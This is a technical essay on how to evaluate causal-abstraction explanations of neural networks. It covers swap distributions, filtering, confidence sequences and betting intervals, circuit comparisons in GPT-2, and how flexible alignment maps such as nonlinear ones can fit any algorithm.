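How rare an error is depends on how one chooses the tests. Someone who knows both explanations of the ranking network can test only lists that start with their smallest number, so that every test distinguishes between the two explanations. Without a rival explanation, one doesn't know where to look and has to rely on random tests or a search for failures.

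Researchers can oversample the tests on which the rivals disagree and still recover the original score. Asiaee lets the evaluator test likely failures more often, then weights each result by the test's intended probability divided by the probability actually used. In the skewed running task, suppose we draw discriminating pairs half the time, although they make up only 9.25% of the intended distribution. Each discriminating pair then counts as 0.0925/0.5 = 0.185 of a test, and each of the others counts as 0.9075/0.5 = 1.815. B fails all the discriminating pairs and passes all the others, so its weighted score is 0.5 × 1.815, which is again 90.75%.

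### Keeping only the inputs that the network answers correctly

Many researchers discard inputs that the network gets wrong before swapping. Pîslar and colleagues did not need to, because they trained GPT-2 until it answered every input in both of their tasks correctly. Alpaca was right 85% of the time, so requiring a correct answer on both the base and the source would leave about 72% of randomly drawn pairs.

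Filtering keeps the network's own mistakes from counting against an algorithm. This matters less when comparing two algorithms on the same swaps, because the network's failures lower both scores equally wherever the algorithms agree. For example, when the faulty network outputs 0 for every swap on the base (0, 0, 1), algorithm A loses eight matches, while algorithm B, with P in the role of b, loses six and gains two. The scores fall to 87.5% for A and 62.5% for B, but A still leads by 25 points, compared with 31.25 without the fault.

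Filtering can also remove the only evidence that separates two rival algorithms. The previous section's other faulty network gets (1, 1, 0) wrong because P computes o1 AND o2 AND o3. An algorithm A′ that computes the same value first and then combines it with o3 by OR describes the network exactly, including the mistake. Over all 64 pairs, A′ scores 100% and A scores 93.75%. Their scores differ because of four pairs, all with (1, 1, 0) as the source. If we discard that input because the network answers it incorrectly, both algorithms score 100%.

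This tie may satisfy a researcher who wants to know how the network reaches its correct answers, but explaining the network's mistakes requires the discarded inputs.

In extreme cases, filtering can reverse the algorithms' ranking. For example, one network always outputs 1, so no swap has any effect. It answers five of the eight inputs correctly.

| Inputs used | "P plays a" | "P plays b" |
|---|---|---|
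| All eight | 62.5% | 56.25% |
| The five it answers correctly | 88% | 100% |

On those five inputs, b and c are always true, so algorithm B predicts an output of 1 after every swap, and its perfect score equals its no-change baseline. A language model that leans toward "yes" has a milder form of the same problem, because filtering leaves too many inputs for which the answer is yes. The share of discriminating pairs and the baseline therefore need to be recalculated after filtering.

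### Mild and severe swaps in a digit classifier

Asiaee's experiment with handwritten digits, used earlier to illustrate thresholds, also varied the strength of the interventions. The competing explanations, which the paper calls "abstractions", are compressed networks without named steps that a person could follow. The experiment is therefore useful for studying how scores change with the choice of swaps, but much less useful for learning what a good algorithm for reading digits looks like.

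The table compares the copies that drop the units that vary least (variance-based pruning) with those that merge units (affine replacement). The earlier scores came from mild swaps, in which each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, so about 26 units were swapped in a copy with 256. Under severe swaps the chance was 50%, so about 128 were swapped.

| Units kept | Variance-based, mild | Affine, mild | Variance-based, severe | Affine, severe |
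|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.689 | 0.559 |
| 128 | 0.917 | 0.956 | 0.493 | 0.483 |
| 64 | 0.633 | 0.929 | 0.364 | 0.462 |

At 256 units, affine replacement and variance-based pruning are nearly tied under mild swaps but 13 points apart under severe ones. At 128 units, affine replacement leads by about 4 points under mild swaps, but variance-based pruning leads by 1 point under severe ones, well within the margin of error. At 64 units, affine replacement leads by about 30 points under mild swaps and 10 under severe ones.

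Stronger interventions therefore don't reliably separate rival algorithms. They may reveal a difference that doesn't appear with mild swaps, as at 256 units, or make both algorithms fail so often that an earlier difference becomes hard to see.

We can't use the simple gap identity to find which tests produced the gap. The swap in the original network depends on the compression method, and Asiaee treats that correspondence as part of the explanation being tested. The two methods are therefore rivals with different alignments, and part of the gap between them can come from tests where they predict the same digit.

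The results for a fourth method, hard pruning, look suspicious. Under severe swaps it scored about 0.10 at all three sizes, which is what guessing among ten digits would give. In an appendix, it scored 0.101 under mild swaps with 384 of the 512 units left, while a copy that had lost the same number of units at random scored 0.988. A fault in how the hard-pruned copies were built or aligned seems more likely than a real difference this large, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

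Asiaee recommends reporting scores for several intervention distributions, including weak and strong ones. This is sensible because neither 10% nor 50% is the correct setting. A high score under mild swaps supports the claim that the compressed network responds correctly to small disturbances, but researchers need severe swaps to test whether it also responds correctly to large ones.

### Changing how the outputs are compared

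The same paper also varied the measure of disagreement. For one compressed network under severe swaps, with the swap probability held fixed, the score was 0.674 when the measure only compared the predicted digits and 0.578 when it was Kullback–Leibler divergence clipped to a fixed range. When each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, the scores under three different measures were between 0.94 and 0.99, and the differences between them were too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

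The two measures give different results because the exact-match test compares only the most probable digit, while the divergence compares the probabilities of all ten. Suppose the original network gives a probability of 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "1", while the copy gives 0.55 and 0.45. Both predict a 7, so the exact-match test scores full agreement, but the divergence is about 0.29. Now suppose the original gives 0.51 and 0.49, and the copy gives 0.49 and 0.51. The predicted digits differ, so the exact-match test scores a complete failure, but the divergence is less than 0.001.

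Either measure can therefore give the lower score. The choice of measure could also reverse the ranking of two rival algorithms, if one usually picks the right digit but with the wrong confidence, and the other gets the probabilities nearly right but often picks the wrong digit when two are almost equally likely. Asiaee's results show how much the measure can change a single score, but they don't include a case where it reversed a ranking.

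A graded measure can help break a near-tie when the rival algorithms predict probabilities, because their predictions differ at least slightly on almost every swap. It doesn't help in the running task, where both algorithms output only true or false and make identical predictions on most pairs.

### States that the network never reaches by itself

Another problem with severe swaps is that a hidden layer with half its values from one image and half from another may be in a state that no single image would produce. Pîslar and colleagues repeat a common argument for interchange interventions, that a state copied from a real run has a definite meaning, fixed by the source input and the algorithm. This is true of the copied part, but its combination with the rest of the base run may still not occur in any real run.

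The same applies to swaps in rotated coordinates. If h is the list of activations at the chosen location, and R is the matrix that reads off the aligned coordinates, the swap replaces the base state with

h_base + Rᵀ(R·h_source − R·h_base).

This replaces the base's values along the aligned directions with the source's values and leaves everything else unchanged. The result may be one that no input would produce.

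The two-unit network for x1 AND x2, which failed 6 of its 32 swaps, shows why allowing only swaps that produce familiar states doesn't work. Each of its four inputs gives a different value of h1 and a different value of h2, so any swap between two different inputs produces a new combination. These make up 24 of the 32 swaps, including the 6 failures. In the other 8, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. If we excluded every unfamiliar state, only these 8 would remain, and the score would be 100% but contain no information about the internal steps.

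Swaps don't cause this problem in the hand-built network for algorithm A, because its output unit receives only P and o3, and all four combinations of their values occur on ordinary inputs.

In the unreachable-states case from the benchmark of Méloux and colleagues, the false explanation is wrong only when the intermediate variable M is 1, which no ordinary input produces. If we ignore noise and copy M from ordinary runs, the correct and false explanations both score 100%. If we instead force M to each of its four possible values (0 to 3) equally often, the correct explanation still scores 100%, but the false one scores 75% because M is 1 a quarter of the time.

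This tie has a different cause from the near-tie under skewed inputs. When o3 is usually true, the pairs that distinguish the algorithms are rare, but a larger sample will contain more of them. Here, adding more ordinary inputs can't break the tie, because none of them sets M to 1.

The two explanations are equally good at predicting what the system does on its own. Someone who plans to edit the system, or expects it to meet new kinds of input, has reason to care about M = 1. But a trained network's behavior in such a state may be an accident, since training never shaped its response there. Asiaee raises a similar concern that extreme results may reflect interventions far outside the network's normal range more than any meaningful causal effect.

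## How large must a difference be before it is more than sampling noise?

Once a researcher has fixed the inputs, the interventions and the measure of agreement, the true fit score is the average over every possible test. We can compute it exactly in the running task, which has only 64 pairs of inputs. A language model has far too many, so researchers average over a sample of tests instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers usually report IIA as a single number, although it comes from a limited sample of pairs and often from a search that involves chance.

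Suppose we draw 100 random swaps to test the claim that P plays b in the network built for algorithm A. The true score is 68.75%, but the measured score would be off by more than 4.6 points in about one sample in three, and by more than 9 points in about one in twenty.

### An interval for a fixed number of tests

The Hoeffding interval gives a margin of error for any score between 0 and 1. If we choose the number of tests n beforehand and draw the tests independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

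|sample average − true average| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Here δ is the chance of error that we accept, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The right-hand side is the interval's half-width. To get a half-width of ε, we need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.689. A half-width of 0.05 requires 3.689/0.005, or 738 tests after rounding up, and a half-width of 0.01 requires 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445. Making the interval five times narrower takes 25 times as many tests.

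Each score for Alpaca came from 1,000 swaps, so its interval extends 4.3 points either side. The intervals for the two boundary algorithms, which scored 90% and 86%, overlap. The other two algorithms scored 70% and 72%, and their intervals lie well below those of the boundary algorithms.

The Hoeffding interval depends only on n and the range of the scores, so it is wide enough for results that vary as much as that range allows. Results vary much less when the true score is near 100%. With 738 tests and a true score of 98%, the usual normal approximation gives a half-width of about 1 point instead of Hoeffding's 5. The same approximation gives a margin of about 2.8 points for the difference between Alpaca's boundary algorithms, so sampling noise alone doesn't easily explain their 4-point gap. But each of those scores was the highest of many, which is a separate problem that we discuss below.

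The formula also requires independent tests, and swaps often share inputs. From 100 inputs we can form 10,000 ordered pairs, for which the formula gives a half-width of 1.4 points. But if the network fails whenever a particular input is the base, all 100 swaps with that base fail together. We then have information about only 100 bases, and the half-width for 100 independent tests is 13.6 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases, because several of its test items paraphrase the same question. Similarly, we could resample whole inputs instead of single swaps.

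### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers often check a score while the tests are still running and stop once the answer seems clear. This breaks the Hoeffding guarantee, which covers only a single check, made at a sample size chosen beforehand. The running average drifts above and below the true value, so each extra check is another chance to find it too far from that value. Someone who stops at the first favorable result is especially likely to stop when the average is too far off.

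Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe this problem in A/B tests, where companies compare two versions of a web page. If there is no real difference, a researcher who keeps testing until an ordinary 5% significance test is positive is certain to get a positive result eventually. Even with 10,000 samples, the false-positive rate can be more than double the intended one. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey respondents who chose at random between two profiles, and tested for an effect after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests found false effects far more than 5% of the time, while tests designed for repeated looks did so less than 5% of the time.

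A confidence sequence repairs the interval by covering every look at once. It is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, C_3 and so on, one for each number of tests, such that

P( the true average is in C_n for every n ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that this is equivalent to requiring a valid interval whenever the researcher stops, for whatever reason.

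Asiaee uses a simple construction that divides the permitted chance of error among all the looks. The look after n tests gets

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²),

and these amounts add up to δ over all n. We then put δ_n into the Hoeffding formula in place of δ. After 738 tests, the half-width is 10.9 points instead of 5. More refined constructions cost less. Howard and colleagues have one that stays within twice the width of an ordinary fixed-sample interval over a very wide range of sample sizes.

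### Betting against a candidate score

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build narrower confidence sequences from an imaginary game. For each possible value m of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that m is wrong. If m is right, the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to profit, so we have good reason to reject m if the gambler becomes rich.

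Let B_t be 1 if test t is a mismatch and 0 if it is a match, so that m is a candidate failure rate. After n tests, the gambler has

K_n(m) = (1 + λ_1(B_1 − m)) × (1 + λ_2(B_2 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(B_n − m)).

The stake λ_t may depend on earlier tests but not on test t itself. It is positive if the gambler expects more failures than m, and negative if the gambler expects fewer.

With m = 0.10 and λ = −0.5, the largest stake Asiaee allows in that direction, each match multiplies the money by 1.05 and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.55, so one mismatch cancels about 12 matches. The game is fair if the true failure rate is 10%, because the average multiplier is then 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1.

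By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair game has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ units. At 95% confidence, we therefore reject a value of m once the gambler has 20 units. The confidence sequence contains the values of m that we have not rejected.

If every test is a match, the gambler's money passes 20 units after 62 tests at the full stake. Asiaee's betting rule starts with a stake of zero and raises it over the first few tests, so it takes 64 tests. Asiaee reports this figure for showing that an uncompressed network, compared with itself, scores at least 0.90. The Hoeffding sequence takes 889 tests to show the same.

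Asiaee also checked how often the intervals contained the true value, using 500 simulated evaluations of up to 2,000 tests for each setting. In the harshest setting, the interval was checked after every 10 tests and the evaluation stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The main text gives the coverage of the betting intervals as 0.930 to 1.000, "always at or above the nominal" level. This claim is correct, because the appendix shows that the 0.930 comes from intervals with a nominal level of 90%. The lowest coverage was 0.966 at 95%, the level used in the paper's main experiments, and 0.992 at 99%. The Hoeffding sequences contained the true value in every run, which means they were wider than necessary.

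### How many tests does certification take?

To certify that a score meets a threshold, a researcher keeps testing until the lower end of the confidence sequence reaches that threshold. Asiaee did this for the compressed digit classifiers under mild swaps, with a limit of 10,000 tests. The table shows the number of tests needed to certify a score of at least 0.90.

| How the copy was made | Units kept | Estimated score | Tests with Hoeffding | Tests with betting |
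|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 512 | 1.000 | 889 | 64 |
| Dropping the least variable | 256 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging | 256 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Merging | 128 | 0.956 | 3,393 | 131 |
| Dropping at random | 256 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| Merging | 64 | 0.929 | More than 10,000 | 1,813 |
| Dropping the least variable | 128 | 0.917 | More than 10,000 | 4,725 |

The number of tests needed rises steeply as the score approaches the threshold. It also depends on luck, since two copies with almost the same score needed 131 and 249 tests. A threshold of 0.95 requires more tests. Even a perfect match then needs 4,172 with the Hoeffding sequence, 738 with a single look at a fixed sample, and 125 with betting.

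Directing the tests toward likely failures did not reduce the number needed. For a copy with a score of about 0.92, random sampling certified a score of at least 0.90 after a median of 1,217 tests over five runs, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 3,800. Asiaee concludes that such a sampler is more useful for showing that a score is low, but random sampling had the lower median for that task too, at 88 tests against 118. With only five runs per sampler, this second comparison is inconclusive.

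Eliminating candidate explanations can take far fewer interventions than estimating an average. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of candidates, runs an intervention on which they disagree, and discards those that predict the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on every intervention up to a chosen cost. On a task with colored digits, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

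The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is on the list. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some certificates were wrong without warning, and 20 random checks exposed 69% of these errors. Elimination is also too strict for most trained networks, because every readable algorithm fails on some swaps and would soon be discarded.

### Comparing two rivals on the same tests

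Two separate intervals are a poor way to compare rivals. It is usually better to run both on the same tests and analyze the difference on each one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for comparing language models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two. If D is the first rival's result minus the second's on the same test, the standard error of the average difference is

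√( Var(D) / n ).

For IIA, D is 1 if only the first rival matches, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is therefore u − g², where u is the share of tests on which exactly one rival matches and g is the gap between their scores.

Suppose two algorithms score 90% and 88% on the same 1,000 swaps. Both match the network on 86.5% of the swaps, only the first on 3.5%, only the second on 1.5%, and neither on 8.5%. The 95% margin of error for the paired difference is about 1.4 points, so the 2-point gap is more than we would expect from sampling noise. If each algorithm were tested on its own 1,000 swaps, the margin would be about 2.7 points and the gap could easily be noise.

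Pairing narrows the margin here because the algorithms often fail on the same swaps, and these shared failures cancel in the difference. In other cases pairing can widen it. In the network whose hidden unit copies o1, with all inputs equally common, the claims "P plays a" and "P plays b" never fail on the same swap, so the paired margin is about 9% wider than the margin from separate samples of the same size.

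Asiaee gives one paired comparison between merging units and dropping them at random, with 256 units left and severe swaps. The estimated difference in the rate of disagreement with the original network is −0.033, meaning the merged copy agreed with the original more often.

| Method | Radius | Interval for the difference | Does it exclude zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.067 | −0.100 to 0.034 | No |
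| Betting | 0.016 | −0.049 to −0.017 | Yes |

The Hoeffding radius is wide partly because a difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, twice the range of a score between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't state the number of tests, but the radius of 0.067 matches what the formula gives for 10,000 tests.

The betting interval extracts more information from the same data without being a more lenient test, since both intervals have a 95% guarantee. A researcher should still choose the method beforehand, because computing both and reporting the preferred result would raise the chance of error.

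The betting interval supports the conclusion that merging does better on these tests, but it doesn't show that the difference is important. If the researcher had decided beforehand that gaps below 5 points don't matter, the same interval would show a near-tie, since it lies entirely within that margin.

### Picking the best of many candidates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the significance test by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after this study, reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. Without a correction, some parts of the model's internal state correlate significantly with whether a film review is positive.

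The same thing can happen when researchers search many locations in a network and report the best score. Suppose 20 locations all have a true score of 70%, and we test each with 200 independent swaps. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 76% on average. The scores for Alpaca are maximums of this kind, so they are probably somewhat too high. The 4-point gap between the boundary algorithms is a difference between two such maximums, and its ordinary margin of 2.8 points doesn't account for the selection.

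The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. All the intervals, including the winner's, then hold simultaneously with the original confidence. With 100 candidates, the number of tests per candidate needed for a Hoeffding half-width of 0.05 rises only from 738 to 1,659.

When there are hundreds of candidates, researchers may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they report. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) screens features extracted from a network's internal states and reports 129 discoveries with this rate limited to 10%. The limit applies to the average over many such screenings, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false.

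Another remedy is to score the alignment on new pairs that were not used to train or select it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the part of a model that holds the carry in an addition problem. The researchers trained the alignment on 1,024 pairs, chose the best of three random starts on another 256, and scored it on 64 new pairs. The final scores for two versions of the model were 1.6% and 12.5%. The Hoeffding half-width for 64 tests is 17 percentage points, which is too wide to rank the two versions but narrow enough to show that neither alignment transfers the carry reliably.

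Fresh tests give an unbiased estimate of the winner's score, but they don't guarantee that the search picked the best candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this distinction for randomized experiments and finds that the right correction depends on whether the researcher cares about estimating the winner's score or picking the best candidate.

### Five circuits in GPT-2

Asiaee applied the same intervals to GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Each candidate was a circuit, a set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that supposedly produces this behavior.

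Each test used a prompt and a corrupted version of it. Asiaee ran the corrupted prompt, copied in the states of the circuit's heads from the original run, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" returned:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted).

Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. Recovery measures how much of the behavior a set of components can restore. Unlike IIA, it involves no high-level algorithm.

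| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Tests to certify 0.90 | Tests to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The last two columns give results for the betting method. With the Hoeffding sequence, the three largest circuits needed almost 2,000 tests to certify 0.90, and the other two did not reach 0.90 within the 2,000-test limit.

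After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding radius was about 0.070, more than five times the whole spread of the averages, so those intervals don't separate any of the circuits. The betting radius was about 0.005. The betting intervals put every circuit above 0.95, but they support few differences:

- The circuits with 9, 11 and 13 heads are indistinguishable.
- The 3-head circuit has a higher average than the 7-head one, but their intervals overlap.
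- The intervals for 7 and 13 heads are just separate. Correcting for five circuits would widen them by roughly a quarter, which could be enough to make them overlap.

A paired comparison could distinguish the circuits better, but the paper gives only one interval per circuit. Asiaee suggests that adding heads brings diminishing returns after the first three. The data fit this, since ten more heads raised the average by less than one point, but they don't show that those ten heads do nothing. The first three may be able to restore the behavior even if the network normally uses all thirteen.

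### Variation that more tests do not remove

All these intervals treat the alignment as fixed. If DAS had started from another random rotation, it might have found a different alignment with a different true score, and running more swaps on the first alignment wouldn't reveal this.

Suppose the alignments' true scores average 90% and vary between starts with a standard deviation of 3 points. Scoring one start with 1,000 swaps gives a total standard error of about 3.1 points. Using 100,000 swaps lowers this only to 3.0, but scoring ten starts with 1,000 swaps each lowers it to about 1.0.

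In the equality task, scoring an alignment on 640,000 independent swaps would give a Hoeffding half-width below 0.2 points. Yet in one case, the best of the three searches that Geiger and colleagues ran for "left equality" seems to have fallen almost 10 points short of what was possible. Taking the best of several starts is a reasonable way to find out how well an algorithm can fit, provided that fresh swaps confirm the score. But when two rivals are a few points apart, the lower score may simply reflect a less successful search.

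Retraining the network adds another source of variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated runs of one training recipe that differed only in random seed. The variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from sampling test questions, which is all the usual error bar covers. The variance between runs matters for a claim that networks trained in a certain way tend to use algorithm A, but not for a claim about one particular network.

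In circuit discovery, the explanation itself may change from run to run. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and measuring the overlap between the resulting circuits, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. It suggests a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 runs on image classifiers, using a method that leaves borderline components undecided. Those runs changed the method's random choices but kept the same images, so they don't test whether the circuit would change with a new sample of data.

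*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that a better search method substantially reduced the variation between batches of similar prompts. Rephrasing the prompts still changed the circuit, because different templates tended to activate different parts of the model. A larger sample from one template would give a more precise score for that template but would not show whether the same circuit explains the model's behavior on other templates.

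## Does the search for internal variables decide which algorithm wins?

Researchers who compare two algorithms usually run a separate search for each and report the best score they find, so the result depends on the searches as well as the algorithms.

Let best(H) be the highest IIA that any permitted alignment gives algorithm H, and let shortfall(H) be how far below it the search ended. Leaving sampling noise aside, the measured gap between two rivals is

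[best(H1) − best(H2)] − [shortfall(H1) − shortfall(H2)].

The second bracket reflects only the searches. The first also depends on the researcher, who decides which alignments to permit.

### How distributed alignment search works

The 2023 contests used distributed alignment search (DAS). Once the researcher has chosen a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, the search starts from a random rotation and repeats these steps:

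1. Pick one or more of the algorithm's variables, a base input, and a source input for each variable.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with each chosen variable set to its value on its source. The output is the target.
3. Run the network on the base and the sources up to the chosen layer, and rotate each set of activations.
4. In the rotated base activations, replace the coordinates of each chosen variable with those from its source.
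5. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
6. Check how much probability the network gives to the target, and adjust the rotation slightly to raise it.

DAS minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the target, but researchers report IIA, which counts only whether the target is the most probable output. These two measures can rank rotations differently. Suppose there are two possible outputs and 100 swaps. One rotation gives the target a probability of 0.51 every time, so its IIA is 100% and its average loss is 0.67. Another gives the target a probability of 0.99 on 90 swaps and 0.30 on the other ten. Its IIA is 90%, but DAS selects it over the first because its average loss is lower, at 0.13.

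Each target in the DAS loss is only an output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out that researchers who use DAS treat a low loss as sufficient evidence for the algorithm. They don't separately check that, without intervention, the network uses the aligned coordinates as the algorithm specifies.

### From single units to nonlinear maps

The rotation is one kind of alignment map, and other invertible transformations can replace it. Each class of map reflects an assumption about how networks store information.

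| Class | What the map does | Assumption about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | Leaves the activations as they are | Each variable has units of its own |
| Rotations | Turns the axes | Variables lie along directions at right angles to each other |
| Invertible linear maps | Also stretches and skews the axes | Variables lie along directions at any angle |
| Nonlinear maps | Bends the space | Variables can have any form that the map can undo |

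Each class includes the ones above it, so moving down the table can raise an algorithm's best score but never lower it.

The difference between rotations and other linear maps is easiest to see when we swap a single coordinate. *Parasite Features* shows that the result is

new state = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] × w,

where h is the list of activations. The swap reads the difference between source and base along the direction r, and writes it along the direction w. With a rotation, r and w must be the same direction. With other linear maps they can differ, as long as r · w = 1, so a swap can read from one place and write to another.

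The third network for the running task shows the effect. It outputs 1 when h1 + h2 + 2·h3 is at least 2. On ordinary inputs, h1, h2 and h3 equal o1, o2 and o3. We swap one coordinate and test all 64 pairs.

Swapping h1 alone scored 87.5% for algorithm A. A rotation scores higher because it allows a swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. This swap replaces the sum o1 + o2 with its value on the source, which is exactly what A requires.

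For algorithm B, h1 is again the best single unit, at 81.25%. Turning the direction 30 degrees from h1 toward h3 raises the score to 84.4%. A linear map can use the coordinates (o1 + o3, o2, o3) and swap the first. The network then outputs 1 when the source's o1 + o3 plus the base's o2 + o3 is at least 2. B outputs 1 only when each sum is at least 1. These rules differ on 8 of the 64 pairs, so the score is 87.5%.

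| Permitted map | "Plays a" (A) | "Plays b" (B) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 87.5% | 81.25% | 6.25 points |
| Rotations | 100% | at least 84.4% | at most 15.6 points |
| Invertible linear maps | 100% | at least 87.5% | at most 12.5 points |
| Any invertible map | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gap between A and B can widen or shrink as the class of maps grows. No linear map brings B to 100% here, but A's lead disappears in the last row.

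### Any algorithm can fit any network

That last row follows from a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network perfectly under these assumptions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we can with strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
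3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network is big enough to give each variable a unit of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one spare unit in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every ordinary input.

The paper argues for each assumption. For example, it proves that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies the second with probability 1, ignoring rounding. But it also notes that the second can fail because some networks discard information, and the third can fail because some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary.

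The proof amounts to building a lookup table. In the third network, we can number the eight inputs from 1 to 8 and have the map turn the activations for input k into (k, k, k). Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, so it determines the value of any variable the algorithm might compute.

Swapping the first coordinate with base k and source j gives the transformed state (j, k, k). If j and k are the same input, the state hasn't changed, and the output is correct by the fifth assumption. In the other 56 cases, no ordinary input produces (j, k, k), so we can let it stand for any unused activations that make the network output what the algorithm implies for that pair.

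A small enough change to the activations leaves the output the same, so infinitely many activation settings produce each output, more than enough to fill the table. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The 56 entries can contain the predictions of A, B, or an absurd algorithm. For example, an algorithm could store o2 and give the wrong answer whenever the stored value differs from the real o2. This algorithm is always right on ordinary inputs and also scores 100%.

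The theorem shows that such a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will find the map or that a learned map will work on new inputs. The paper describes the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network and of every swap. For these reasons, the paper also tests what happens in practice.

### Perfect scores on networks that cannot do the task

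For their nonlinear maps, they used reversible networks. Each layer splits the activations into two halves and adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function undoes the step. Adding layers or making them wider makes the map more flexible.

They first repeated the hierarchical equality comparison on a network with 16 units per layer. With rotations, the scores of "both equalities" and "left equality" dropped sharply by the third layer, as in 2023. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer. The flexible map therefore produced a near-tie and removed the evidence about where the network computes the equalities.

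The first-object algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the layers contain the first object's identity but that the nonlinear map was too small to use it. A 50-point gap between two algorithms may therefore arise because one is harder to fit, even when a perfect map exists for both.

With the most flexible map, the search also gave the "both equalities" algorithm a score of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

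The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. The team tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, but the nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. For the two smallest models, this accuracy was lower after training than before, though the algorithm could still be aligned with them.

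A random network that can't do the task can still get a perfect score because of the map. In an ordinary run, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network fails. But a swap between two different inputs creates a new state, which the map can translate into activations that happen to produce the right name.

When the team trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, so the map seems to have learned something close to the lookup table in the proof.

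Rotations followed the model's real abilities more closely than nonlinear maps did. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training, while rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. This is a reason to trust the simpler maps more, though the paper presents it as an intuition without a formal justification. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

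### The dispute over subspace illusions

Restricting the search to rotations rules out the lookup table, but Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that swapping along a rotated direction can create "interpretability illusions". In these cases, the swap changes the output through units that have no effect in an ordinary run.

Their example is a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2·h2 + h3. Only h3 carries x to the output, because the output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 is always 0.

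Take x = 1 as the base, which gives the state (1, 0, 1), and x = 5 as the source, which gives (5, 0, 5). There are at least two ways to make the output 5:

- Swap h3. The state becomes (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5.
- Swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The second swap works for every pair of numbers, so it scores 100% without intervening on h3. It reads the difference from a unit that doesn't affect the output and writes part of that difference into a unit that is normally inactive.

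To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split the swapped direction into a part that doesn't affect the next layer (its component in the null space) and a part that does. They then swap along the second part alone. If the effect shrinks a lot, they call the original result an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that h3 itself fails this test. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the second part changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears. The same calculation for the halfway direction, the supposed illusion, gives 2.6, so it does better on the test than the unit that really carries the number.

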